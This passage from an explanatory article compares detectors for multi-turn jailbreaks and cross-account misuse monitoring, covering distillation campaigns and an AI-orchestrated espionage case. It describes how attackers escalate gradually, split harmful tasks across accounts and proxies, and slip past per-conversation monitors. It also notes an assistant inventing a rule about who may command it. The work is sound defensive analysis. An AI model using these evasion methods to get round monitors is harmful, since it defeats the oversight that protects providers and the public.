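DeepContext blocks the conversation at message 7. The seven scores average only 0.22, so their average would not have triggered a block at a threshold of 0.5, a value consistent with the blocks in the published transcripts. Their maximum would have, but only because the scores already take earlier messages into account. The example doesn't show what message 7 would have scored by itself, so one can't tell how much of its 0.860 comes from the earlier messages and how much from an alarming last request.

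The score rose from 0.148 to 0.418 when the assistant answered, before the user had written anything new. A second published transcript, from a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, shows why this can be a problem. A user asked who was authorised to change the model's data, and the assistant replied that only representatives of the event's organiser were. That reply alone raised the score from 0.074 to 0.436. The user then asked who the assistant thought the user was, which brought the score to 0.541 and led to a block. The user claimed to be an administrator only after the block.

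DeepContext's risk score therefore rose one message before the claim. But a curious user might have asked the same question, and most of the rise came from the assistant's own words. An assistant that malfunctions by making up a rule about who may give it orders can raise the user's risk score.

The test used 210 attacks and 800 benign conversations. DeepContext caught 83% of the attacks with a precision of 86%, which implies about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the benign conversations. The next-best guard model, Llama Prompt Guard 2, caught 60% of the attacks with a precision of 76%. Highflame, which makes DeepContext, ran the test itself, and no independent laboratory took part.

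### Reading the turns as a sequence

Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a hierarchical transformer that rereads the conversation so far at each turn, carrying no state over from the previous one. First, a language model processes every turn separately and produces a summary of 768 numbers for each, along with a similar list for each token. A second network then takes the summaries, each marked with its turn's position and speaker, and compares every turn with every other. It can also look up individual words in any turn. The output is the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

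Splitting the work this way saves a lot of computation. A transformer, the network behind most language models, compares every token with every other. A conversation of 24 turns with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, so it needs about 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Processing the turns one at a time needs 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, and the second stage adds comparatively few. The detector drops anything beyond 256 tokens in a turn and everything before the last 24 turns, so in a long conversation it may lose the opening message in which a nurse explained her job.

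Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 14,038 conversations, 8,182 safe and 5,856 jailbreaks. It caught 92.10% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.80% of the safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, caught 78.30% and wrongly flagged 5.80%. The detector's precision, the share of flagged conversations that were jailbreaks, was 95.90%. It would be much lower in live traffic, where attacks are rare, because 42% of the test conversations were jailbreaks.

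In one variation on the design, the researchers removed the ability to look up individual words. Recall barely changed, at 90.76%, but the false-positive rate rose to 5.08%. They attribute the extra false alarms to benign instructional conversations. A tutorial also starts with the basics and gets more specific with each question, so the pattern of turns alone is not enough to distinguish teaching from steering.

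### Rules about defined facts

SpecGuard, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in Guangzhou, uses text patterns instead of a trained detector. Li and colleagues wrote 52 patterns for English and Chinese to establish 15 facts about each turn, meaning a user message and its reply. Six facts concern the user's message, such as whether it pursues a harmful objective or asks the assistant to continue. Seven concern the reply, such as whether it contains procedural detail or effectively refuses. The other two concern the conversation history.

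Ten fixed rules then combine the facts. Four look at a single turn and six at two neighbouring turns. One of the six, put into words, is:

- At some turn, the user pursues a harmful objective.
- At the next turn, the user asks the assistant to continue, and the reply contains substantive, specific content and does not effectively refuse.

A small program with three states checks this rule. It starts in a waiting state and moves to a pending state when the first condition holds. If the second condition holds at the next turn, it moves to a violation state and stays there. If not, it stays pending if the user has restated the objective and returns to waiting otherwise. Between turns, the program keeps its current state for each such rule and a record of which earlier turn established an objective. With this record, a rule can refer to something the user said much earlier without linking turns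 at random.

| Test set | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% |
| SafeMTData, English | 90.7% | 3.6% |

Li and colleagues also ran the four single-turn rules alone on the same facts. Adding the six rules about neighbouring turns caught 172 more bad conversations in the English part of SafeDialBench, with 14 more false alarms. It caught 184 more on SafeMTData, with 5 more false alarms, and 25 more on the Chinese part of SafeDialBench, with 1 more false alarm. This is better evidence for the value of turn order than the averaging experiment, because only the rules that connect turns changed.

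The false-positive rates are harder to interpret because SafeDialBench counts a conversation as bad only if the assistant gave a violating reply. Flagging an attack that the assistant refused therefore counts as a false positive, so the 10.7% is not the share of innocent users whom SpecGuard would flag. The high recall should also be treated with some caution, since hand-written patterns often fail when people phrase things in new ways. The researchers say they finalized all patterns and rules before the evaluation, but an independent replication would be useful.

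### The shape of a conversation's path

A more abstract approach treats a conversation as a path. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, convert each message into an embedding, treat the embeddings as points in space, and measure the line that connects them. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but the idea works in two. If three messages lie at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), then:

path length = 3 + 4 = 7

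displacement = √(3² + 4²) = 5

directness = 5 / 7 ≈ 0.71

Directness is near 1 when a conversation heads straight for its goal and near 0 when it wanders back to its starting point. Other features measure whether the path loops, how evenly it moves, and how long a coordinate keeps falling. PsychoPass calculates these features for the whole conversation, the user's messages and the assistant's messages. A simple classifier then turns them into a score. Between turns, PsychoPass needs to store only the points.

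PsychoPass predicts which simulated attacks on a model will succeed. Its data consist of 7,525 attacks on four models, all using one method of gradual escalation. A program plays the attacker, another model judges each reply, and the attack ends when it succeeds or after eight turns. The data contain no innocent conversations, so the results don't measure false alarms on ordinary users.

The classifier had an AUROC of 0.991, but almost all of this came from conversation length. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, and guessing gives 0.5. Successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran to the limit of eight. Removing the number of turns from the features made no difference, because path length grows with every turn, so it carried the same information.

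Ozmen and Majumdar then cut the conversations to their first six turns and left out those that had ended sooner. In the remaining 2,926 conversations, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The best version caught 68% of the successful attacks, and its precision implies that it also flagged about 40% of the failed ones. Only about one successful attack in eight lasted long enough to be included, so the result mostly excludes attacks that succeeded quickly.

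They also estimate how much of the original result length explains. If the features follow a normal distribution, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to d = 3.35, and 0.70 to d = 0.74. If length and shape are independent within each group, their squared distances add up, so shape accounts for 0.74² / 3.35², or about 5%, and length for the other 95%. This is a rough figure, since the two AUROC values come from different sets of conversations.

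### Could length explain the other results?

Any test in which attacks and benign conversations differ in length has the same weakness. The attacks in DeepContext's test had a median of 7 turns and a maximum of 49, while the benign conversations had a median of 4 and a maximum of 18. A detector that checks every turn has more chances to fire in a long conversation. If it fired at random on 1% of turns, it would flag 3.9% of four-turn conversations and 6.8% of seven-turn ones. A recurrent network can also learn to raise its score with every turn.

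Length is unlikely to explain the whole result. The other detectors had the same extra chances to flag long conversations and did worse. In the word game, DeepContext's score fell after the first message. On a test with single messages, where length can't help, it caught every jailbreak at 95% precision. But Albrethsen and colleagues give no results for attacks and benign conversations of equal length, so the size of length's effect remains unknown.

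Hu and colleagues took more care to control for length. They included 278 safe conversations chosen for that purpose, typically with 20 or more turns and up to 102. Even so, length may explain one of their findings. They measured how much weight the detector gives to each turn and found that at turn 21 one measure was 16 times higher in jailbreaks than in safe conversations. They interpret the growing ratio as an implicit detector of escalation. The same pattern would appear if more of the jailbreaks than of the safe conversations reached turn 21, and Hu and colleagues do not report matching the two groups by length.

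The strongest evidence against a length effect comes from SpecGuard. Li and colleagues split their results by length and found F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.98 in conversations of three or four turns, about as high as in longer ones. A detector that mainly counted turns would do badly on conversations so similar in length.

The direction of the bias also differs between datasets. The successful attacks in PsychoPass are short, while the attacks in DeepContext's test are long. A detector that learned either rule would fail on the other data, and in the shop it might flag customers for being thorough. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend that researchers report results both with and without equalised lengths. An operator can run a simpler check by using the number of turns as the only score and comparing its performance with the detector's.

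### Innocent conversations that get more specific

Besides long benign conversations, a good test needs conversations in which someone's legitimate work goes deeper into a sensitive subject. These are the hardest innocent cases. A nurse may ask what a drug does, then which doses are dangerous, then how to treat an overdose. Her questions become more specific and alarming with every turn, as an attacker's would.

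None of DeepContext's benign sources focuses on work such as nursing, so they provide little evidence about nurses. The sources cover general chat, calls to software tools, instruction following and a helpful assistant, with 200 conversations each. DeepContext reports some false alarms in complex conversations with tool calls, where technical instructions apparently looked like an attack.

The safe conversations in the hierarchical transformer's data include 192 on sensitive topics with innocent intent and 190 about legitimate security testing, together 4.7% of the safe set. Hu and colleagues report no separate error rate for these 382 conversations, and the overall rate is little guide to how often the detector wrongly flags them. A false-positive rate of 2.80% means about 229 false alarms among 8,182 safe conversations. If all of those false alarms had been among the 382, the detector would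 have wrongly flagged 60% of them, and the overall rate would still be 2.80%. That is an extreme case, but false alarms tend to cluster by subject, as the refusals of the security students in the previous section did.

SpecGuard's 3.6% false-positive rate on SafeMTData may be the closest available figure, because Hu and colleagues took their 192 innocent conversations on sensitive topics from the same collection. If SpecGuard's 1,154 negatives from that collection are also innocent conversations on sensitive topics, it wrongly flagged about 42 of them.

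Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained TRACE, a language model, to reason about the user's intent before it answers. They generated 600 training conversations in which the user's questions escalate over up to three turns towards a sensitive but legitimate request. The model learns to write down the best case for an innocent reading of the conversation and the best case for a hostile one, rate the plausibility of each from 1 to 10, and then decide whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or decline. In tests of excessive refusal, it complied with 93.3% of requests on average. TRACE is meant to answer users rather than monitor logs, but a test for monitors could use similar data, pairing each escalating attack with an innocent conversation that escalates at the same pace and on a similar subject.

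### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

A detector may also do well on a test because its training data included the same attack methods. Removing duplicate conversations does not solve this problem, because two conversations with different text can follow the same script.

Hu and colleagues removed duplicates with five separate checks, including matches on the first or last user message, but their training data cover largely the same strategies as the test, such as gradual escalation, false pretexts and reformatting earlier answers into harmful content. More than half of the test's jailbreaks are machine-generated, and 729 are harmless conversations with one hostile message inserted. The 92.10% figure was therefore measured on a mixture of known strategies, some of which involve no gradual steering.

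In DeepContext's test, 70 of the 210 attacks come from two collections that also supplied training data, though not the same conversations. The company keeps the full training set private, so outsiders can't check the other 140 for overlap. PsychoPass covers only one method of attack and leaves open whether the same features would work on others.

SpecGuard has no trained parameters, and Li and colleagues fixed its rules before testing it on SafeMTData, whose attacks reach their goal through harmless-looking questions about related people and things. Its recall there was 90.7%, somewhat lower than on the other two sets. This is encouraging, although they drew on published studies of gradual attacks when they wrote the rules, so they already knew something about this kind of attack.

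Miah and colleagues used a stricter design, keeping two of their seven attack methods out of training. Attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average against TRACE, compared with 74.9% against the model without this defence. That average includes the five methods used in training, so it can't show how often new methods would succeed.

### Choosing a detector

The four designs differ most in when they can raise a flag and in what they tell a reviewer.

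| Detector | Earliest flag | Reported speed | What a reviewer sees | Errors on innocent users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | Any message | 19 ms per turn on a graphics processor | A score for each message | About 3.5% |
| Hierarchical transformer | Any user message, but untested | None | One probability | 2.8% |
| PsychoPass | After two turns, weakly | None | Measurements of the path | Not tested |
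| SpecGuard | When the assistant has drafted a reply | 13.8 ms per turn on an ordinary processor | The rule, the turns and the matching text | Unclear, since negatives can include refused attacks |

The error rates can't be used to rank the detectors, because each comes from a different test. The average number of turns before detection can also mislead, because it leaves out the attacks a detector missed. The guard model Qwen3Guard flagged attacks after 3.12 turns on average, compared with 4.24 for DeepContext, but it caught only 36% of the attacks, presumably the obvious ones. A more useful measure would be how many attacks a detector flags before the assistant provides anything harmful.

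PsychoPass was designed for early warning, and from the first two turns of an attack it had an AUROC of 0.61. Llama Guard 4 did no better than chance on the same turns. An AUROC of 0.61 is too low to justify blocking anyone, but an operator could use PsychoPass's scores to decide which conversations to check with a slower detector. SpecGuard can't warn at this stage, since each of its rules requires evidence from the assistant's reply. But it can hold back a drafted reply while it checks the rules, so the user need not see the harmful answer.

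DeepContext and SpecGuard are both fast enough to run during a conversation. Without a graphics processor, DeepContext takes 474 ms per turn, which users might notice. SpecGuard's 13.8 ms is an average over four parallel processes, so one turn may take up to about 55 ms. The hierarchical transformer must rerun its second stage for every new message, though an operator could store the summaries of earlier turns.

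SpecGuard gives the best explanations. Each alarm lists the rule, the turns involved and the matching text. Li and colleagues replayed 1,652 of these explanations from randomly generated sequences of facts, and all of them reproduced the original decision. This confirms that the explanation is the basis for the alarm, but the facts can still be wrong. If a text pattern wrongly labels a novelist's plot as a harmful objective, replaying the explanation will reproduce the same false alarm. A reviewer who sees the matching sentence can recognise the mistake and dismiss the flag, which is much harder with only a score of 0.86.

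## Query patterns that appear only across many accounts

Suppose a stranger wants the addresses of six of the shop's customers. If one account asks for all six in a day, the monitor from the first section gives it a score of 8 and flags it. If six accounts ask for one address each, each account scores (1 − 1.2) / 0.6, or about −0.3, which is slightly below average, so none of them looks unusual even though the requests are the same.

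AI companies have reported people using many accounts to collect a model's answers in bulk and train a competing model on them, or to split a harmful task into parts that look harmless. Cross-account monitoring, which scores related sessions from different accounts together, can reveal these patterns. The operator first has to decide which accounts or requests belong together, and a mistake at that step can put an innocent customer in a suspicious group.

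### Bulk extraction of a model's abilities

Distillation means training a less capable model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, but many forbid outsiders to do the same. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

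| Company | Alleged exchanges | Abilities it allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The totals average about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic doesn't give the period, but a programmer who uses Claude all day could send that many in a few weeks, so the volume per account would be a weak signal. Total volume is also unreliable, because an attack can involve relatively few queries. DeepSeek's alleged share is only about 1% of the exchanges, and Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that Google described an attack on its Gemini model that used 100,000 queries.

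Anthropic relies more on how the requests resemble each other. Its example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back up its findings with complete reasoning. Any analyst might write that once, but Anthropic says the prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The company lists three hallmarks of distillation: a large volume of requests concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is especially useful for training a model.

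Other signals each appeared in only one of the alleged campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns, which Anthropic interprets as an attempt to spread the load and avoid detection. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

### Allegations and replies

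The logs support some of these claims better than others. Anthropic can see directly that many accounts send variations of one prompt. It says it identified the companies behind them from network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details, and that in some cases other firms had observed the same actors. It reports that metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's traffic matched that company's public product plans. But Anthropic has no logs of any training, which would have taken place on the accused companies' own computers.

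Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic published neither log data nor error rates. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with the three companies and uses the same report to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

CNN asked all three companies for comment on the day of the accusation, but its report, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026), includes no reply from any of them. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected in July to similar American claims about Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, and pointed to a lack of evidence.

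On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including the original three, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to the news site MeriTalk. The next day, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry's statement was a response to the agencies, not a company's reply to Anthropic's evidence.

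Anthropic has since made much larger claims in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), accusing seven Chinese laboratories and attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign allegedly sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A person is unlikely to keep up that pace by hand, so simple limits on each account could have helped detect the campaign.

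Anthropic says that in another campaign, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six requests per account per day. Those customers had all kinds of tasks, so looking for narrow focus or repeated wording would reveal little. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude. Those people were using Claude for their own purposes, so their sessions may contain no sign of distillation.

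### How an operator can compute the signals

Anthropic does not publish its formulas, but an operator can build simple versions of most of these signals. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

Narrow focus can be expressed as entropy, a measure of how evenly a group's requests are spread over topics:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of requests on topic i. A group that splits its requests evenly among eight topics has an entropy of 3 bits, while one that sends 90% of its requests about coding and 10% about data analysis has 0.47 bits. Entropy depends on how finely the operator divides the topics, since the operator may treat coding as one category or split it into fifty.

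The operator can find repeated prompt structure across accounts with the same comparisons that reveal repetition within one account, such as shared three-word groups or embeddings. The useful count is the number of different accounts that sent a version of the same text. Longer shared texts are better evidence of a common source, because two strangers may easily both write "summarise this" but are unlikely to write the same 60-word instruction independently.

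For timing, the operator can count the minutes in which two accounts were both active and compare the count with chance:

expected shared minutes = (active minutes of A × active minutes of B) / total minutes

If two accounts are each active for 60 of a day's 1,440 minutes, they will overlap by chance for an average of 2.5 minutes, so an overlap of 45 would be remarkable. If both belong to people who work the same eight-hour day, their activity falls within the same 480 minutes, and the expected overlap rises to 7.5. An operator who ignores working hours will therefore overestimate how closely colleagues coordinate.

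Judging how quickly a group of accounts switches to a new model also requires a comparison group. Suppose the group moves half its traffic within a day. That is ten times the 5% for all customers, but only slightly more than the 40% for software companies that always test new releases.

### Evaluation suites, resellers and batch jobs

Several ordinary uses of a model can produce every one of these signals. Researchers run evaluation suites, which are fixed sets of questions for measuring what a model can do. Resellers sell access to other companies' models, often as part of their own products. Batch jobs process many records with the same instructions.

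| Signal | Evaluation suite | Reseller | Batch job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow focus | Covers one ability, such as coding | Serves one trade | Handles one type of document |
| Repeated prompts | Puts each question into the same template | Adds the same instructions to every customer's message | Repeats its instructions for every record |
| Synchronised timing | Runs many questions in parallel | Spreads traffic over several access keys | Starts at the same hour every night |
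| Shared payment | One laboratory pays | One company pays for all its customers | One company pays for all its departments |
| Fast switch to a new model | Starts on release day, when interest is greatest | Changes the default for everyone at once | Follows a single change of settings |

Evaluators resemble distillers because they also want many answers about one ability as quickly as possible. They often have a model grade answers against a rubric, which is one of the uses Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. The main difference is that evaluators calculate a score from the answers while distillers train a model on them, but neither step appears in the provider's logs.

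Further details can help distinguish distillation from legitimate high-volume use. A suite of 500 test questions run 20 times produces 10,000 requests but only 500 distinct questions, whereas someone collecting training data has a reason to keep adding new ones. If a reseller passes on an identifier for each user, its traffic should show many people with different habits. A batch job usually contains material that fits the customer's business, such as an insurer's claims. These are only tendencies, and a company that generates new test questions every day would still look like a distiller. An operator can also ask the customer, since a research group or an insurer can usually explain a large job.

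### Linking accounts without linking everyone

An operator that looks for links among many accounts must compare a huge number of pairs. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would form about 288 million pairs. If a rule wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, it would produce around 288 false links. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so the same rule would produce about 500,000 false links.

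False links do more damage if the operator also groups accounts that are connected only through other accounts. If account A shares a payment card with B, and B shares a network address with C, an operator might put all three in one group even though A and C have nothing in common. In a network with random links, a single giant group starts to form once accounts average more than one link each. The million accounts above have just reached that point. If the rule's error rate doubles to two in a million, the giant group contains about 80% of all accounts.

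Real errors tend to concentrate in places such as universities and large offices, so the group would look different. But the calculation still shows why an operator shouldn't merge accounts on a single weak link. Requiring two signals helps if they have different innocent causes. A shared company card and a shared office address both follow from having the same employer, so the second adds little evidence.

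Correctly linked accounts may still serve different customers. Anthropic says the accused companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access through networks of accounts. It describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Its September report adds that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In these cases, shared payment and timing identify the proxy service rather than the company that wanted the answers.

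Anthropic also reports that proxy services use stolen access keys, so one account's log can contain both the owner's normal work and a stranger's requests. Grouping whole accounts would treat the owner as part of the campaign, and if the operator suspended the group, the owner would be suspended too. It is safer to group individual requests by content and time, then check which accounts they came from.

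The same difficulty affects the totals in the February report. To count 16 million exchanges, Anthropic must have separated distillation traffic from the proxies' other traffic. It doesn't explain how, so readers can't tell how many of the exchanges might have come from the proxies' ordinary customers.

### A harmful task divided into parts

Requests that belong to one extraction campaign look alike, but the parts of a divided task may have little in common. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites fraudsters who used language models at each step of applying for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for a cover letter in one request and an answer to an interview question in another, as honest applicants also do. The paper's proposed defence keeps a record of each user's past requests under a stable identifier, so it is less effective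 when the parts come from different accounts.

The best-known case of a divided task is an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software split the attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and collected the results across many sessions. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests.

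Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they identified them and notifying the organisations affected. They used Claude to analyse the large amount of data involved.

The report names several patterns that became clear from the activity as a whole. At the peak, the agents sent thousands of requests, often several per second. The web summary of the case first gave the rate as thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later. The model also read a lot of data but wrote little text, which indicated that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. Anthropic estimated from the tempo, volume and pattern of requests that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself.

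A high request rate and a high ratio of input to output tokens are good evidence of automation but weak evidence of espionage. If an agent reads 200,000 tokens of a database and writes a 1,000-token summary, the ratio is 200. A law firm that has a model read through contracts may have the same ratio, and a programming agent with several helpers can send more than one request a second. Companies also pay security testers to attack their systems, and the testers' sessions would contain many of the same steps as a real attack.

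The tasks themselves can provide better links. If one session reveals the name of an internal server and a prompt on another account later includes it, information has probably passed between the two accounts, especially if the name is rare. A shared target also suggests a link, but colleagues at a testing firm would share targets too, so the operator still has to find out whether the target gave permission.

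Anthropic's report does not explain how the investigators linked the accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe the investigation as stitching together evidence from separate agent sessions. Some of the intrusions had already succeeded by the time it was complete. The researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, therefore built a monitor that connects sessions while requests are still coming in.

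### Periodic clustering

An older approach is to collect conversations for a while, then cluster them by similarity. Clio, which Anthropic presented in December 2024 as a privacy-preserving way to study how people use AI, is an example. Clustering by embedding may group parts of one campaign even if they come from different accounts.

Periodic clustering suits questions that can wait, such as which new kinds of misuse appeared last month. It analyzes all the collected conversations together, so a conversation from Friday can change how the operator interprets one from Monday. But even an hourly analysis might come too late to prevent harm, because an attacker who sends two requests a second makes 7,200 in an hour.

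Running the analysis after every request would take too much computation. Comparing each of N stored conversations with every other takes on the order of N² comparisons. For about 27,500 conversations, the size of one of the collections in Brown and colleagues' test, that is roughly 750 million. Comparing just the new request with every stored conversation takes 27,500 comparisons, which is still too many for a large service that must answer quickly. If the operator instead compares the new request with stored summaries of, say, 500 clusters, it needs only 500 comparisons.

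### A monitor that groups requests as they arrive

The monitor from Brown and colleagues uses such summaries. It handles each new request as follows:

1. A standard monitor, in this case a language model that reads only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The monitor computes an embedding of the conversation so far.
3. It compares this embedding with the centre of every existing cluster and finds the most similar one. If even that similarity is below a fixed limit, it opens a new cluster. Otherwise, it adds the conversation to the cluster and updates the centre.
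4. The cluster keeps its suspicious conversations in a list, without duplicates and with the highest scores first. The monitor adds up the k highest scores and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. It also requires k earlier conversations above a minimum score.
5. If the cluster meets these conditions, or if the new request has a fairly high score of its own, a second language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier conversations. It then allows or refuses the request. All other requests go ahead without this check.

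Suppose k is 4, the minimum score is 0.3 and the threshold for the sum is 1.6. Four accounts have sent requests about the same server, with scores of 0.45, 0.42, 0.40 and 0.38. A standard monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would flag none of them. The scores add up to 1.65, so the next request in the cluster goes to the second model.

Adding only the highest scores prevents harmless traffic from hiding the suspicious requests. If a hundred conversations that score 0.05 join the cluster, the average score falls to about 0.06, but the sum of the top four remains 1.65. Adding all the scores would cause false alarms, since the hundred harmless conversations would add 5 to the total and any busy cluster would eventually cross the threshold.

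The second model has explicit instructions to give strong weight to similar offensive steps in different sessions and less weight to repetition within one session. It also has instructions not to refuse a request only because it mentions vulnerabilities or security exercises.

### How the test worked

To get attacks whose parts were known, Brown and colleagues had a program divide practice hacking exercises among several AI agents. Each agent had its own conversation and received a task that looked like ordinary engineering. The monitor saw only the agents' conversations, not the program that directed them. For the test, the researchers treated all such exercises as forbidden, but they do not claim that a real service should refuse them.

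A separate experiment confirmed that attacks spread across several conversations are hard to detect by checking one conversation at a time. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack that divided a task within a single conversation, but only 20% of those that spread it over several. When the task was spread out, the agents could complete almost the whole break-in before the monitor reacted.

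For the main test, the researchers hid 50 divided tasks among harmless conversations from programming agents and web assistants. They used either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one (for instance, 27,200 for 272) and repeated the test five times with new harmless conversations. The standard monitor and the new one both used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge, so a difference in models cannot explain the results.

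The researchers' own work could easily look like an extraction campaign, because they sent tens of thousands of conversations to one OpenAI model with the same safety prompt and asked for a score each time. An OpenAI monitor looking for narrow, repetitive grading tasks would have had good reason to flag them.

### Recall, false alarms and speed

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall (campaigns) | False-positive rate (conversations) |
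|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the cross-account monitor caught 65.8% of the campaigns and the standard monitor caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. When each was set to catch 85%, the standard monitor wrongly flagged about twice as many harmless conversations as the cross-account one.

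In each row, recall is the share of campaigns in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which it refused something. At a rate of 1.47%, the monitor wrongly refused something in about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations, far more than the number of campaigns in the test.

Counting by campaign also makes detection look easier than it is for a single request. If a monitor had an independent 10% chance of catching each harmful request, it would catch at least one request in about 65% of ten-request campaigns, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.65. Even if that request is refused, the others might all succeed. The refusal is useful only if it comes early or leads the operator to investigate the rest of the campaign.

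Brown and colleagues measured how many harmful steps an attacker completed before the first refusal. At the 99th percentile, where refusals came latest, the count was 25.4 with the cross-account monitor and 37.2 with the standard one, a reduction of about 30%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the cross-account monitor was set to catch 85.0% of campaigns and the standard one 68.3%. A missed campaign counts at its full length, so part of the gain may come from catching more campaigns rather than catching the same ones sooner. Both monitors missed well over 1% of campaigns, so the 99th percentile may also largely reflect the length of the missed campaigns.

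For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to that of the standard monitor, because the only added step was the comparison with the cluster centres. The remaining requests had to wait for the second model. If that took two seconds for 1% of requests, the average delay would rise by only 20 milliseconds, but the people affected would notice the full two seconds. The same people might often be affected, such as security engineers whose requests keep falling into suspicious clusters.

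### What happens as traffic grows

The cross-account monitor does worse when there is more harmless traffic. When it caught about 85% of campaigns, its false-positive rate was roughly 3% with 10 harmless conversations per harmful one, and 4.30% with 100. Because there were also ten times as many harmless conversations, the number wrongly refused rose from about 80 to about 1,170. Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage over the standard one persists but narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large.

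The standard monitor judges each conversation separately, so more traffic produces more false alarms but doesn't raise the false alarm rate. In the cross-account monitor, innocent conversations can affect whether others are flagged, so the rate can rise with traffic.

Suppose, for example, that 1% of harmless conversations on a subject wrongly get a middling score, and that four such scores trigger the second model. The chance of at least four is about 0.07% in a cluster of 40 harmless conversations and 57% in a cluster of 400. Once that happens, the second model has to examine new requests in the cluster even if nobody has attacked anything, and the evidence it reads consists of false alarms from other people's conversations.

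Smaller clusters or a time limit on old evidence would reduce this effect, but either would make a slow campaign easier to miss. Large services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the test probably understates their false-alarm problem. An operator could filter out clearly harmless traffic first, and the researchers say the monitor partly depends on this filtering.

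### One attacker or many strangers

Six testers spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They produced over 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. The tests showed that parts of one attack sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous conversations stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. In response, the researchers compared each request with several related clusters instead of one, removed duplicates, and passed on only the highest-scoring evidence.

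Unexpectedly, the monitor in this exercise also flagged ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts accumulated in other sessions, even when the testers had switched accounts, because they kept reusing variations of the same text. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose with length at first, then leveled off. Memory across several accounts may therefore help a monitor catch persistent jailbreakers more than a longer memory of one conversation would.

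In the exercise, though, the researchers knew that a small team was behind the attempts. In live traffic, many strangers may copy the same jailbreak from a public website. Each copy is still an override attempt, but the copies are not evidence of a coordinated campaign. Forty students doing the same security exercise on the same evening may also look like a coordinated campaign, though they have done nothing wrong. If the second model treats their sessions as independent confirmation of an attack, it is mistaken, because the sessions all have the same cause.

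The false-positive rates are weak evidence about such groups, because the harmless conversations in the test came mainly from general programming and web tasks. A better test would add classes, companies and online communities whose members ask related questions for a shared, innocent reason, and would count how many of these groups the monitor flags as well as how many conversations.

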